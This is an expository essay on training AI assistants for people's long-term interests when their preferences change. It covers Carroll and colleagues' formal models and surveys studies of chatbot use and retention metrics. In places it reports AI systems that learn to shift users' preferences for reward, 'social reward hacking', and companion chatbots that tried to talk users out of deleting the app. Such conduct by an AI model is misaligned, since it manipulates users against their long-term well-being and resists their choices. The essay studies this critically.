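The first two conditions supply information and time. The third takes account of what people want to want, so if a person hated someone but wished to be free of that hatred, it would not count as a reason to harm the other person. "Coherent" means that the system acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and gives strong, settled wishes more weight than weak or confused ones.

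Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. It is short if the user would change their mind as soon as they heard that the office was closing, and long if the conclusion would baffle them even after years of education.

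The further people's extrapolated selves are from their present selves, the less the system should do based on the extrapolation, although even a distant warning can be a reason to hold back. If people's far-future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, that may justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not urging people to eat more of them. Yudkowsky thinks people who help one another should follow a stricter rule and do only what a friend would readily agree to, because people predict badly and are too inclined to run other people's lives.

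That limit seems sensible for today's chatbots as well. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, reserves the full proposal for an extremely advanced system whose makers are extremely confident they can align it with complicated targets. The summary gives no procedure for rating a reply about a job.

### Six things an assistant could follow

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares informed preferences with five other possible targets. Suppose the user asks an assistant to write a resignation letter:

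| Target | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Write exactly what the user asked for, even if they gave the wrong leaving date |
| Expressed intentions | Write the letter the user meant, with the right date |
| Revealed preferences | Infer what the user prefers from their behaviour, such as three earlier letters they never sent |
| Informed preferences | Do what the user would want if they were rational and informed |
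| Interest or well-being | Do what is objectively best for the user, considering things like health, security and relationships |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as the user or society defines this |

Gabriel sees informed preferences as an improvement on revealed ones because they leave out many errors caused by ignorance and poor reasoning. But nobody can observe informed preferences directly, so a developer has to correct the preferences people show and justify the correction. Gabriel also cites the philosopher David Hume's view that a person can be fully informed, choose effective means and still want to harm themselves or others. Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with principles that allow self-direction within limits.

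*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also treats informed preferences as only a partial solution. An AI system might infer what someone would want after learning more or thinking harder, but people's values also change for other reasons.

### Use that people would not choose

People can act against their own considered preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

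In their model, a user consists of an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. After each post or video, there is a probability $p$ that system 1 carries on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. There is also a probability $q$ that system 2 still wants more. While it does, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average, and each item always costs $W$, the value of doing something else. The expected net value of a session to system 2 is

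$$\frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

and the expected number of items viewed is

$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants. The second covers the part after system 2 would stop, when system 1 keeps going and the user only loses time. System 2 foresees this and stays away if the expected net value is negative.

Suppose $\bar v = 3$ and $W = 1$:

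| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A company that measured only session length would see the same rise from 5 items to 9 in the second and third rows, although the user gains in one and loses in the other. If it kept making the content more moreish, sessions would lengthen until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions gives the user no net value, even though the company in their model aims only to make its users happy.

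They suggest asking users how much time they wanted to spend and comparing it with the time they actually spent. In the third row, the user wanted 5 items and viewed 9. The survey would help a company judge how much to trust its usage data. Eliminating unwanted use is not a good goal in itself, because people who never visit have no unwanted use either, and moreish content can also be more valuable.

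The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones, so it can't show that reflective judgements should take priority. Someone who meant to ask a chatbot one question and stayed for an hour may have acted compulsively, or may have found the conversation better than expected. Asking them afterwards could help to tell which happened.

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) propose asking users to judge a recommender system, such as the one behind a video feed, after reflection. The system would show users a summary of the past month's recommendations and of how they had used the service. Users would spend some time reflecting on the summary, then rate how happy they were with what it showed or how well it matched their goals. The technology industry has used versions of this idea, sometimes called "the regret test".

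A monthly review would give users time to reflect, information about their own behaviour and a longer period to judge. It might also reduce duration neglect, since a user who sees "31 hours" doesn't have to remember how long they spent. But the summary would influence their answers, because the same month could look quite different as a total number of hours than as a list of the ten best conversations. Stray and colleagues propose the review but do not test whether it produces better judgements.

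### Whether repeated judgements agree

If reflection brings people closer to a settled view, their answers should become steadier. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

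Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people would not recognise them. More than 1,200 people passed the attention checks, but the analysis covers only the 404 more persistent participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

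On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features conflicted.

A changed answer could mean a changed view or a slip. To tell these apart, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. They then used the models from different sessions to predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance. Suppose someone favours the patient with more children on Monday and the one with more years to gain on Thursday. If they still give children the same weight in their other choices, the switch was probably a slip or a near tie. If their other choices have also shifted towards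 years gained, they may be using a different rule.

| | Similar models across sessions | Different models across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The table does not show how many people changed their minds. The researchers split the participants at the median on each measure, so about half would have counted as unsteady however consistent everyone was. Sixty choices are also few for estimating eight weights, and careless answers would make the models differ too. The models matched slightly less closely when more time separated the sessions (correlation −0.12), which is better evidence of real change because random slips alone should not increase with the gap.

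The people with steady answers came to rely more on the features that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers, or they may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, cannot show why a particular person changed, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

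When a model was trained on one person's choices, its error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for those who were steady on both. Giving more weight to recent answers would help if the unsteady people's views were developing, but if they were answering carelessly, it would only fit the model to noise in their latest answers.

The study offers little support for simply telling raters to slow down. People who took longer over the repeated comparisons gave slightly less consistent answers, even after the researchers allowed for how difficult each person found each comparison. Thinking longer may not have been the cause, because people probably linger over choices they feel torn about, and the measure of difficulty may not fully capture this. A fair test would randomly assign some raters extra time, which Keswani and colleagues did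 not do.

### Asking raters about the long run

Asking raters a different question is cheaper than bringing them back for five sessions. For *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) recruited 161 people who worked in jobs such as teaching, counselling and human resources to judge replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each post had four replies: two from Reddit users, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. The raters did not know which was which.

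Raters first ranked the four replies by overall effectiveness. They then ranked the replies again by long-run benefit, after reading the instruction "Imagine they follow this advice consistently over the next few months". The instructions also told them to consider whether the advice was feasible, whether the person would stay motivated and whether the benefits would last.

Both rankings put the AI replies above the Reddit ones, and the gap was wider for long-run benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about equally well overall. GPT-4o ranked higher on long-run benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

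In a second study, 49 raters compared edited versions of replies to 25 of the posts. Reddit comments revised by a language model did best overall, while revised GPT-4o replies did best on long-run benefit. Training a model on overall ratings could therefore favour a different kind of advice from training it on ratings of long-run benefit. With so few raters, this difference in rankings needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

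The long-run question always came second, so raters had spent more time with the replies by the time they answered it. Some may also have assumed that a new question called for a different ordering of the replies. It is therefore hard to attribute the difference in their answers to the wording alone, though an effect of wording would fit the small shifts that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues produced by rewording a question about a delivery game.

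Kumar and colleagues measured what raters thought would help, and did not follow up with anyone who used the advice. The raters had no more information for the second ranking than for the first. A teacher who imagines the next few months may well prefer a modest plan to an inspiring one, but still has to guess from one Reddit post whether the person who wrote it will keep to the plan.

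## Whose judgement counts when the person changes

Someone who judges advice by imagining the next few months can assume that the person following it will want much the same things throughout. Over ten years, that assumption is often wrong. A banker who retrains as a nurse may come to care much less about money, and an assistant that encouraged the move would have helped cause that change. If the person would have hated a nurse's life when they were a banker but loves it now, more information may not make the two judgements agree.

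### Alice's two requests

Carroll and colleagues start with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. She may be having a weak moment, or she may have decided that she had been worrying too much.

The second half of the example is more troubling. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing people's health worries satisfies them more than continually encouraging good habits. It therefore helps Alice stop worrying, and she ends up eating badly and truly content. At the time of her first request, she would have been horrified by this outcome.

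To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. The usual version has one fixed reward function. Theirs, a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states the outside world can be in, $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions the AI system can take. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything about the person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the score that a person in state $\theta$ gives to action $a$ when it takes the world from $s$ to $s'$. $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so the system's actions can change the person as well as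 their surroundings.

The worried Alice and the contented Alice are two values of $\theta$, and they would score the same burger differently. Each also has opinions about what the system should do when Alice is in the other state. The first request was one such opinion, an instruction about how to treat a later Alice who disagreed.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total when $R_\theta$ scores every step, whatever state the person is in at the time. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ the person could reach. Deciding whether to order the burger is ambiguous in this sense, but booking a dentist appointment that both Alices wanted would not be.

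### Changing Bob

Their main worked example concerns Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. He scores the system's actions like this:

| | System leaves him alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

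If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the first conspiracy theory lowers the total by 100, because natural Bob is still the judge. After that, converted Bob gives each one 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system never shows them | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Whenever the horizon is longer than two steps, the system does best by converting him. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click comes from the person as they are at that moment.

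Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and cannot return to the first after switching to the second. If the system can eventually get a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person.

Adding the scores also assumes that natural Bob's −100 and converted Bob's 100 are on the same scale. Natural Bob could say −1,000 instead to show that he really minded, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores to outvote him, and neither would have a reason to stop.

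Scoring every outcome by Bob's initial preferences protects him from unwanted conversion only if he starts in his natural state. In that case, leaving him alone earns 10 a step and conversion loses 100, so the system leaves him alone. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he drifts back to his natural state, it converts him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on fresh feedback may not help, because converted Bob will confirm that he likes things as they are.

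Lock-in can also happen in less dramatic cases than conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot might learn what a client wants in the first week, when he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It could then keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Scoring outcomes by a person's initial values can even reward a system for changing those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates it −10 at every step. A system that scores outcomes by his original ambition would still push him into poetry and keep him there.

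### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They differ mainly in whose values score each step.

| Objective | Whose values count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | It favours making people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier selves have no say, so converting Bob pays even in one step (100 against 10) |
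| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in bad values, or make Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | It gives up on helping people's values improve beyond that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how their values develop | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves little except doing nothing |
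| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It still favours influence that pays immediately, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Someone has to pick the set, and pursuing it can still change the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could reach | Each possible self has a veto, so doing nothing may be all that passes |

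The last one is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy passes only if every reachable self expects it to do at least as well as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score for policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ scores every step, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one where no other is better for one self without being worse for another. This protects natural Bob, because he would veto any conspiracy theory, but it would also let a person's most stubborn possible self block a good teacher.

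Carroll and colleagues place the usual training of chatbots on human feedback closest to the final and myopic objectives, because people judge a reply after reading it. If a reply flatters a user or makes them overconfident, it has already changed them slightly by the time they press the thumbs-up. The change from one reply is usually trivial, but such changes matter more when a company collects ratings from people who have used its product every day for a year.

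Changing the horizon helps in some cases and hurts in others. A system that looks only a few steps ahead can't learn a form of influence that takes longer than that, and slower influence may not bring enough reward within those steps to be worthwhile. With a horizon of two steps, for example, converting Bob isn't worthwhile. But a short horizon also leaves out later harms. Clickbait gets a good immediate response but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead will show it to a user who still trusts the recommendations, while one that looks further ahead has an incentive not to. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

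Eight failures in toy problems do not prove that every objective fails, or that any of these would do badly in most real products. Constrained real-time reward, for example, might suit a music app well enough. Another of their examples has wider consequences. Diana is scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired.

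These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the other system to convert Bob, yet a formula that uses only the scores and the effects of each action has to treat the two cases alike. A developer who wants different behaviour must add other facts, such as whether the change leaves the person believing falsehoods or whether they agreed to it beforehand. Such facts do seem to belong in a complete description of Bob and Diana, but including them means deciding which facts make a change good, and people's ratings don't settle that.

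Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help friends through large changes without a theory of whose values count. They suggest aiming for trade-offs that people find acceptable instead of a single correct objective.

### Present aims, whole lives and weighted selves

*Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) describes the self-interest theory, under which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, giving equal weight to all parts of his future. Under the present-aim theory, he has most reason to do what would best fulfil the aims he has now. If fast food is bad for Alice over her life as a whole, then under the self-interest theory she has most reason not to order it. Under the present-aim theory, what she has most reason to do differs between the two days because her aims have changed.

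In Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that the self-interest theory is in an unstable position between morality and the present-aim theory, because it treats differences between people as supremely important and differences between times within a life as unimportant. Suppose a moralist asks why Alice should put herself before other people, and she answers that her reasons depend on who she is. A present-aim theorist can then ask why they don't also depend on the time at which she acts. If she need not share the aims of strangers, it is unclear why she must now serve aims she won't have until she is sixty.

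In Parfit's original example, a young man wants above all to write poetry, and not just on condition that he will go on wanting to. When he is older, the desire has gone, although he thinks as well of poetry as ever. It would be odd to tell him that his old desire gives him a reason to write poems now. But if past desires count for nothing, anyone who says that future desires count fully has to explain the difference. Parfit himself preferred a critical version of the present-aim theory, on which some aims can be irrational to have, so wanting something need not give a person a reason to pursue it.

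Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, rejects the choice between now and later and treats the problem as one of combining judgements, much as a group does. The value of an outcome $o$ is a weighted average of the values that the person's past, present and future selves would give it:

$$V(o) = \sum_i w_i V_i(o), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Pettigrew argues that future selves deserve some weight in a decision because it affects them. Past selves may deserve some too, if their sacrifices put the person where they are now.

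In Bob's case, whether the rule favours conversion depends on the weights. If the system leaves him alone, he remains natural Bob and values each step at 10. If it converts him, his present self values each step at −100 and his later selves value it at 100. With a total weight of $w$ on the later selves, conversion is worth $200w - 100$ a step, so it wins when $w$ exceeds 0.55. Over three steps with equal weights, the two later selves have two-thirds of the weight and conversion wins, which matches the real-time result. A developer could protect Bob by giving his present self more than 45% of the weight, but the same weights would leave Diana on the sofa.

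An average also lets large gains for one self make up for large losses to another. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) illustrates a different rule with an assistant that books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, the assistant counts how often each friend has had their favourite kind of food. It then multiplies the counts, treating each friend at each stage as a separate individual. A zero for anyone at any stage makes the product zero, so neglecting one self can't be offset by indulging the rest. The method doesn't work for Bob's scores as they stand, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one.

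Some philosophers think that all of this rests on a mistaken view of a person as a series of short-lived selves with competing claims. Christine Korsgaard, replying to Parfit in 1989, argued that people must see themselves as one agent over time to act at all, since a self that lasts a day can't have a career or a friendship. Marya Schechtman, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), argued that people make themselves into persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories, so an isolated moment of a life is not a person with its own interests.

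They would probably both be uneasy about another of Parfit's examples. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that he will become conservative, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he begs her. Korsgaard objects that the nobleman treats his later opinions as something to predict and guard against, when they are his own and he could try to stay true to his ideals.

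Alice's first request resembles the nobleman's. If Korsgaard is right, the assistant shouldn't just choose between two Alices. It could remind her why she made the rule and ask whether those reasons still hold, which treats both requests as hers. This seems a better first response than any of the eight formulas would produce on its own. But it works less well when the system has helped shape the person's account of their life. Converted Bob, for example, can give a coherent account in which he was asleep for forty years and then woke up.

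### Choices that change the chooser

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices that can change the person who makes them, such as whether to become a parent. Someone who has never had a child can't fully know what it will be like for them, however much they read. Having the child may also change what they value, so even a perfect forecast of their later satisfaction would be a forecast for a somewhat different person.

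This causes trouble for a popular test of good influence. Nudges are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. Their supporters say a nudge should make people better off by their own judgement. In 2019, Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the worry that if a nudge leads to a transformative experience, people may later approve of it only because it changed their values. Pettigrew takes up this worry and looks for a replacement test based on the weighted average.

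A low rate of regret is therefore weaker evidence of good advice than it looks when the advice concerned a choice that can change a person's values. Buying a television without 8K resolution doesn't do that, so the shoppers' hindsight ratings don't have this problem. But suppose an assistant persuades a thousand people to leave secure jobs, and 90% are glad five years later. They may have discovered that they were right to leave, or they may have become people who look down on secure jobs. Ignoring their verdict would be as wrong as taking it at face value, because the same reasoning would imply that no parent could be right to be glad they had children.

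Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. An assistant could put that question to the user who is thinking of resigning. The user can answer it on the first day, without predicting how satisfied they would be after changing.

### Evidence that AI use shifts preferences

Researchers have begun to measure whether talking to AI systems changes what real people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a significant emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of that preference. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

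Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that the choice of whom to confide in is path-dependent, meaning that past experience steers later choices. The numbers of people in each group show where the gap came from:

| Chat partner | Preferred an AI before | Preferred an AI after |
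|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger (415 people) | 62% | 46% |

Talking to an AI barely changed the overall preference for AI, while talking to a stranger shifted many people's preference towards strangers. Many had expected a human listener to judge them and found that the stranger didn't. The experiments show that a few minutes of conversation can change whom people want to talk to, but they are poor evidence that a single chat with an AI draws people away from others.

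The month-long study, which the team ran with OpenAI, is better evidence of that. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both.

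| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because topics were assigned at random, the difference between the first and last rows is good evidence that personal conversations caused a shift. The drop in choosing a human was not significantly larger in the open-ended group than in the non-personal group. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end, but this is only a correlation, and people who seek comfort will receive more of it.

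The results cover 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who disliked the daily chats may have been more likely to drop out. Shi and colleagues also measured stated preferences and did not check whom people later confided in.

The participants' values may not have changed. In the short experiments, people came away thinking that AI offered more emotional support than they had expected. If the same happened over the month, participants may have wanted a good listener all along and only changed their view of where to find one. Carroll and colleagues' $\theta$ covers changes in beliefs as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate the two.

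### Rules for influencing people

Recent proposals accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and try to say which influence is acceptable. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, discuss lasting relationships between people and chatbots, in which each keeps adapting to the other. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer chats, but harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues mention companion chatbots that tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

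Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas for a single user. The first is whether a system should satisfy the user's present wants or challenge them for the sake of the future self. The second is how people can make choices that are really their own when a system keeps shaping their preferences. The third is how to value AI companionship without losing human company. They suggest that a system could make some help slower or harder to get so that people keep their skills, and could use evidence and argument to support a change the user has asked for. They ask how to discount long-term well-being against present well-being, but don't propose a rate.

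Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, offer something closer to a set of rules. A system may pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** It must not cause too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person at the end must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
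- **Bounded influence.** It must not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The third has the most definite formula:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \leq B$$

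At each time $t$, $d$ measures the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy $\pi$ and those expected under a comparison policy $\pi_0$. The total distance must stay within a budget $B$, and the distance at each step has its own limit. For a teaching system, the comparison could be with a human tutor rather than with doing nothing.

These rules can treat Bob and Diana differently, which no formula based only on their scores could do. Reflective endorsement would allow both changes, since Bob is delighted once he is converted. But if the conspiracy theories are false, epistemic integrity forbids converting him, while exercise need not give Diana any false beliefs. Reflective endorsement decides Derek's case, because the unhappy poet would wish things had gone differently.

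The banker who became a nurse is a harder case. The change was gradual, it involved no false beliefs and the nurse endorses it, so whether an assistant may encourage it depends mostly on the size of $B$. Kanwal and Tran do not specify that size, how to measure distance between preferences or what to use for comparison. They also accept that comparing against what would happen without intervention protects people poorly when they are already on a harmful path, as in addiction. They have not tested the constraints on a working system.

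Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude instead that preferences which change and depend on context can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant. They propose aligning it with the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. Professions already have such standards for clients who change their minds. If a client who once said "never let me sell in a panic" panics and wants to sell, a financial adviser will usually remind them of what they said, perhaps ask them to wait a day, and then sell if they insist.

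An assistant could treat Alice the same way, and could ask the user with the secure job at the outset how to respond if they later changed their mind. The adviser's standard works partly because the adviser did not spend the year in between making the client more inclined to sell. An assistant that talks to someone every day would also need a rule for changes it helped cause.

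## Training on long-term outcomes

A developer who has decided whose judgement should count still needs data on how people fare after a conversation. Waiting decades for those data is impractical, so companies look for something they can measure sooner. The measures easiest to obtain are already in their usage records.

### Hearts and return visits

Retention is the share of users who still use a product after a given time, and a company can measure it without surveying them. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows they found ChatGPT useful enough to return to.

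Whether a user returns is known too late to score a single reply, so Meta used heart reactions as an earlier signal. Han and colleagues found that new users whose rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active 8 to 14 days later, after adjusting for how much they used the chatbot that first day. The same difference in the rate of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 40% of users would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds would make it about 42%.

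This correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts brings users back, because cheerful people may both give more hearts and return more often. The team then trained three versions of the chatbot that gave different weights to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
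|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. That would be a loss for the user with the secure job, because the best part of the drier reply was its question about savings. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it tended to give lower scores to justified refusals.

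The live test measured hearts, not retention, and the earlier link between the two may not hold after training. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) call this danger metric gaming in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a report on a workshop with 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Suppose people who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60. A team could raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seventh day, but the people this brought back would not be the committed users who had made the figure a predictor of 60-day activity.

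### Why continued use is not benefit

Companies have already tried several such measures in recommender systems. Stray and colleagues describe how early systems maximised clicks and so rewarded attention-grabbing titles. Companies then added measures such as time spent on a page. Stray and colleagues point out that moving from clicks to time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but could increase addiction. Platforms later turned to retention and other measures of long-term value. Denton and colleagues argue that these still mostly measure value to the platform, and that pursuing them often fails to reduce problems such as addiction and weakened relationships, or makes them worse.

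Waiting longer does sometimes change what a company learns. Sigerson and colleagues collected several examples:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group | After a month, people saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active overall |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group |
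| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | After a year, it was higher than in the comparison group |

In each case people eventually used the better product more. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare and mostly involved content quality, pricing or taking too much money from players of online games. At Netflix, a review of 200 experiments found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time.

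None of this shows that users benefited, because the later outcome still measured business success. If a feature is compulsive at both two weeks and two months, the early and late measurements will agree. In the two-system model, moreish content had the same effect on usage figures as content people valued.

With a chatbot, a return visit is even harder to interpret. A user who got good advice about their job may have no reason to come back, while one who now takes every disagreement with a manager to the chatbot will come back daily. OpenAI partly accepts this, saying that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. But it also expects that people who benefit from ChatGPT will want more from it and subscribe "for the long haul".

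### Which reply made the difference?

A developer could instead ask people how their lives are going. Suppose a user receives 240 replies from an assistant over eight weeks, then rates their life 6 out of 10, down from 7. A reply in the second week may have led to a quarrel with their manager, or the user may just have had flu. The rating doesn't show which replies mattered, if any did. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a later result is called the credit assignment problem. Discounting doesn't solve it. With γ = 0.99 per reply, the first reply would get about 9% as much credit as the last, regardless of how each affected the user's life.

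Denton and colleagues note that people meet AI systems alongside many other personal and social influences, which makes long-term effects hard to trace to particular model behaviours. A randomised trial deals with part of this problem. The developer gives one group of users the current assistant and another group a version that asks about savings before it encourages anyone to resign. Three months later, the developer compares the groups' average well-being. Flu and quarrels should affect both groups about equally, provided the groups are large enough. The number of people needed in each is roughly

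$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's well-being normally varies. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size $d$. To detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, the developer needs about 39,200 users per group. If one in ten users answers the survey, the developer has to invite about 392,000 per group.

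An average effect of 0.02 standard deviations could come from a large benefit to a few people. Suppose one user in twenty asks about a major decision, and better advice raises those users' well-being by 0.4 standard deviations. The average over all users is then 0.02. If the developer could identify these users before assigning them to a version, about 98 per group would be enough to detect the effect. Selecting users this way wouldn't help if a small effect were spread evenly over everyone, as a gradual loss of patience with friends might be.

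The largest companies have enough users for such trials. But each trial produces only one comparison between two versions, and the result arrives months after the developer needed it. By contrast, a contractor who ranked nine answers for InstructGPT produced 36 comparisons in one sitting. Outcome trials are therefore much better suited to testing a finished assistant than to training one.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

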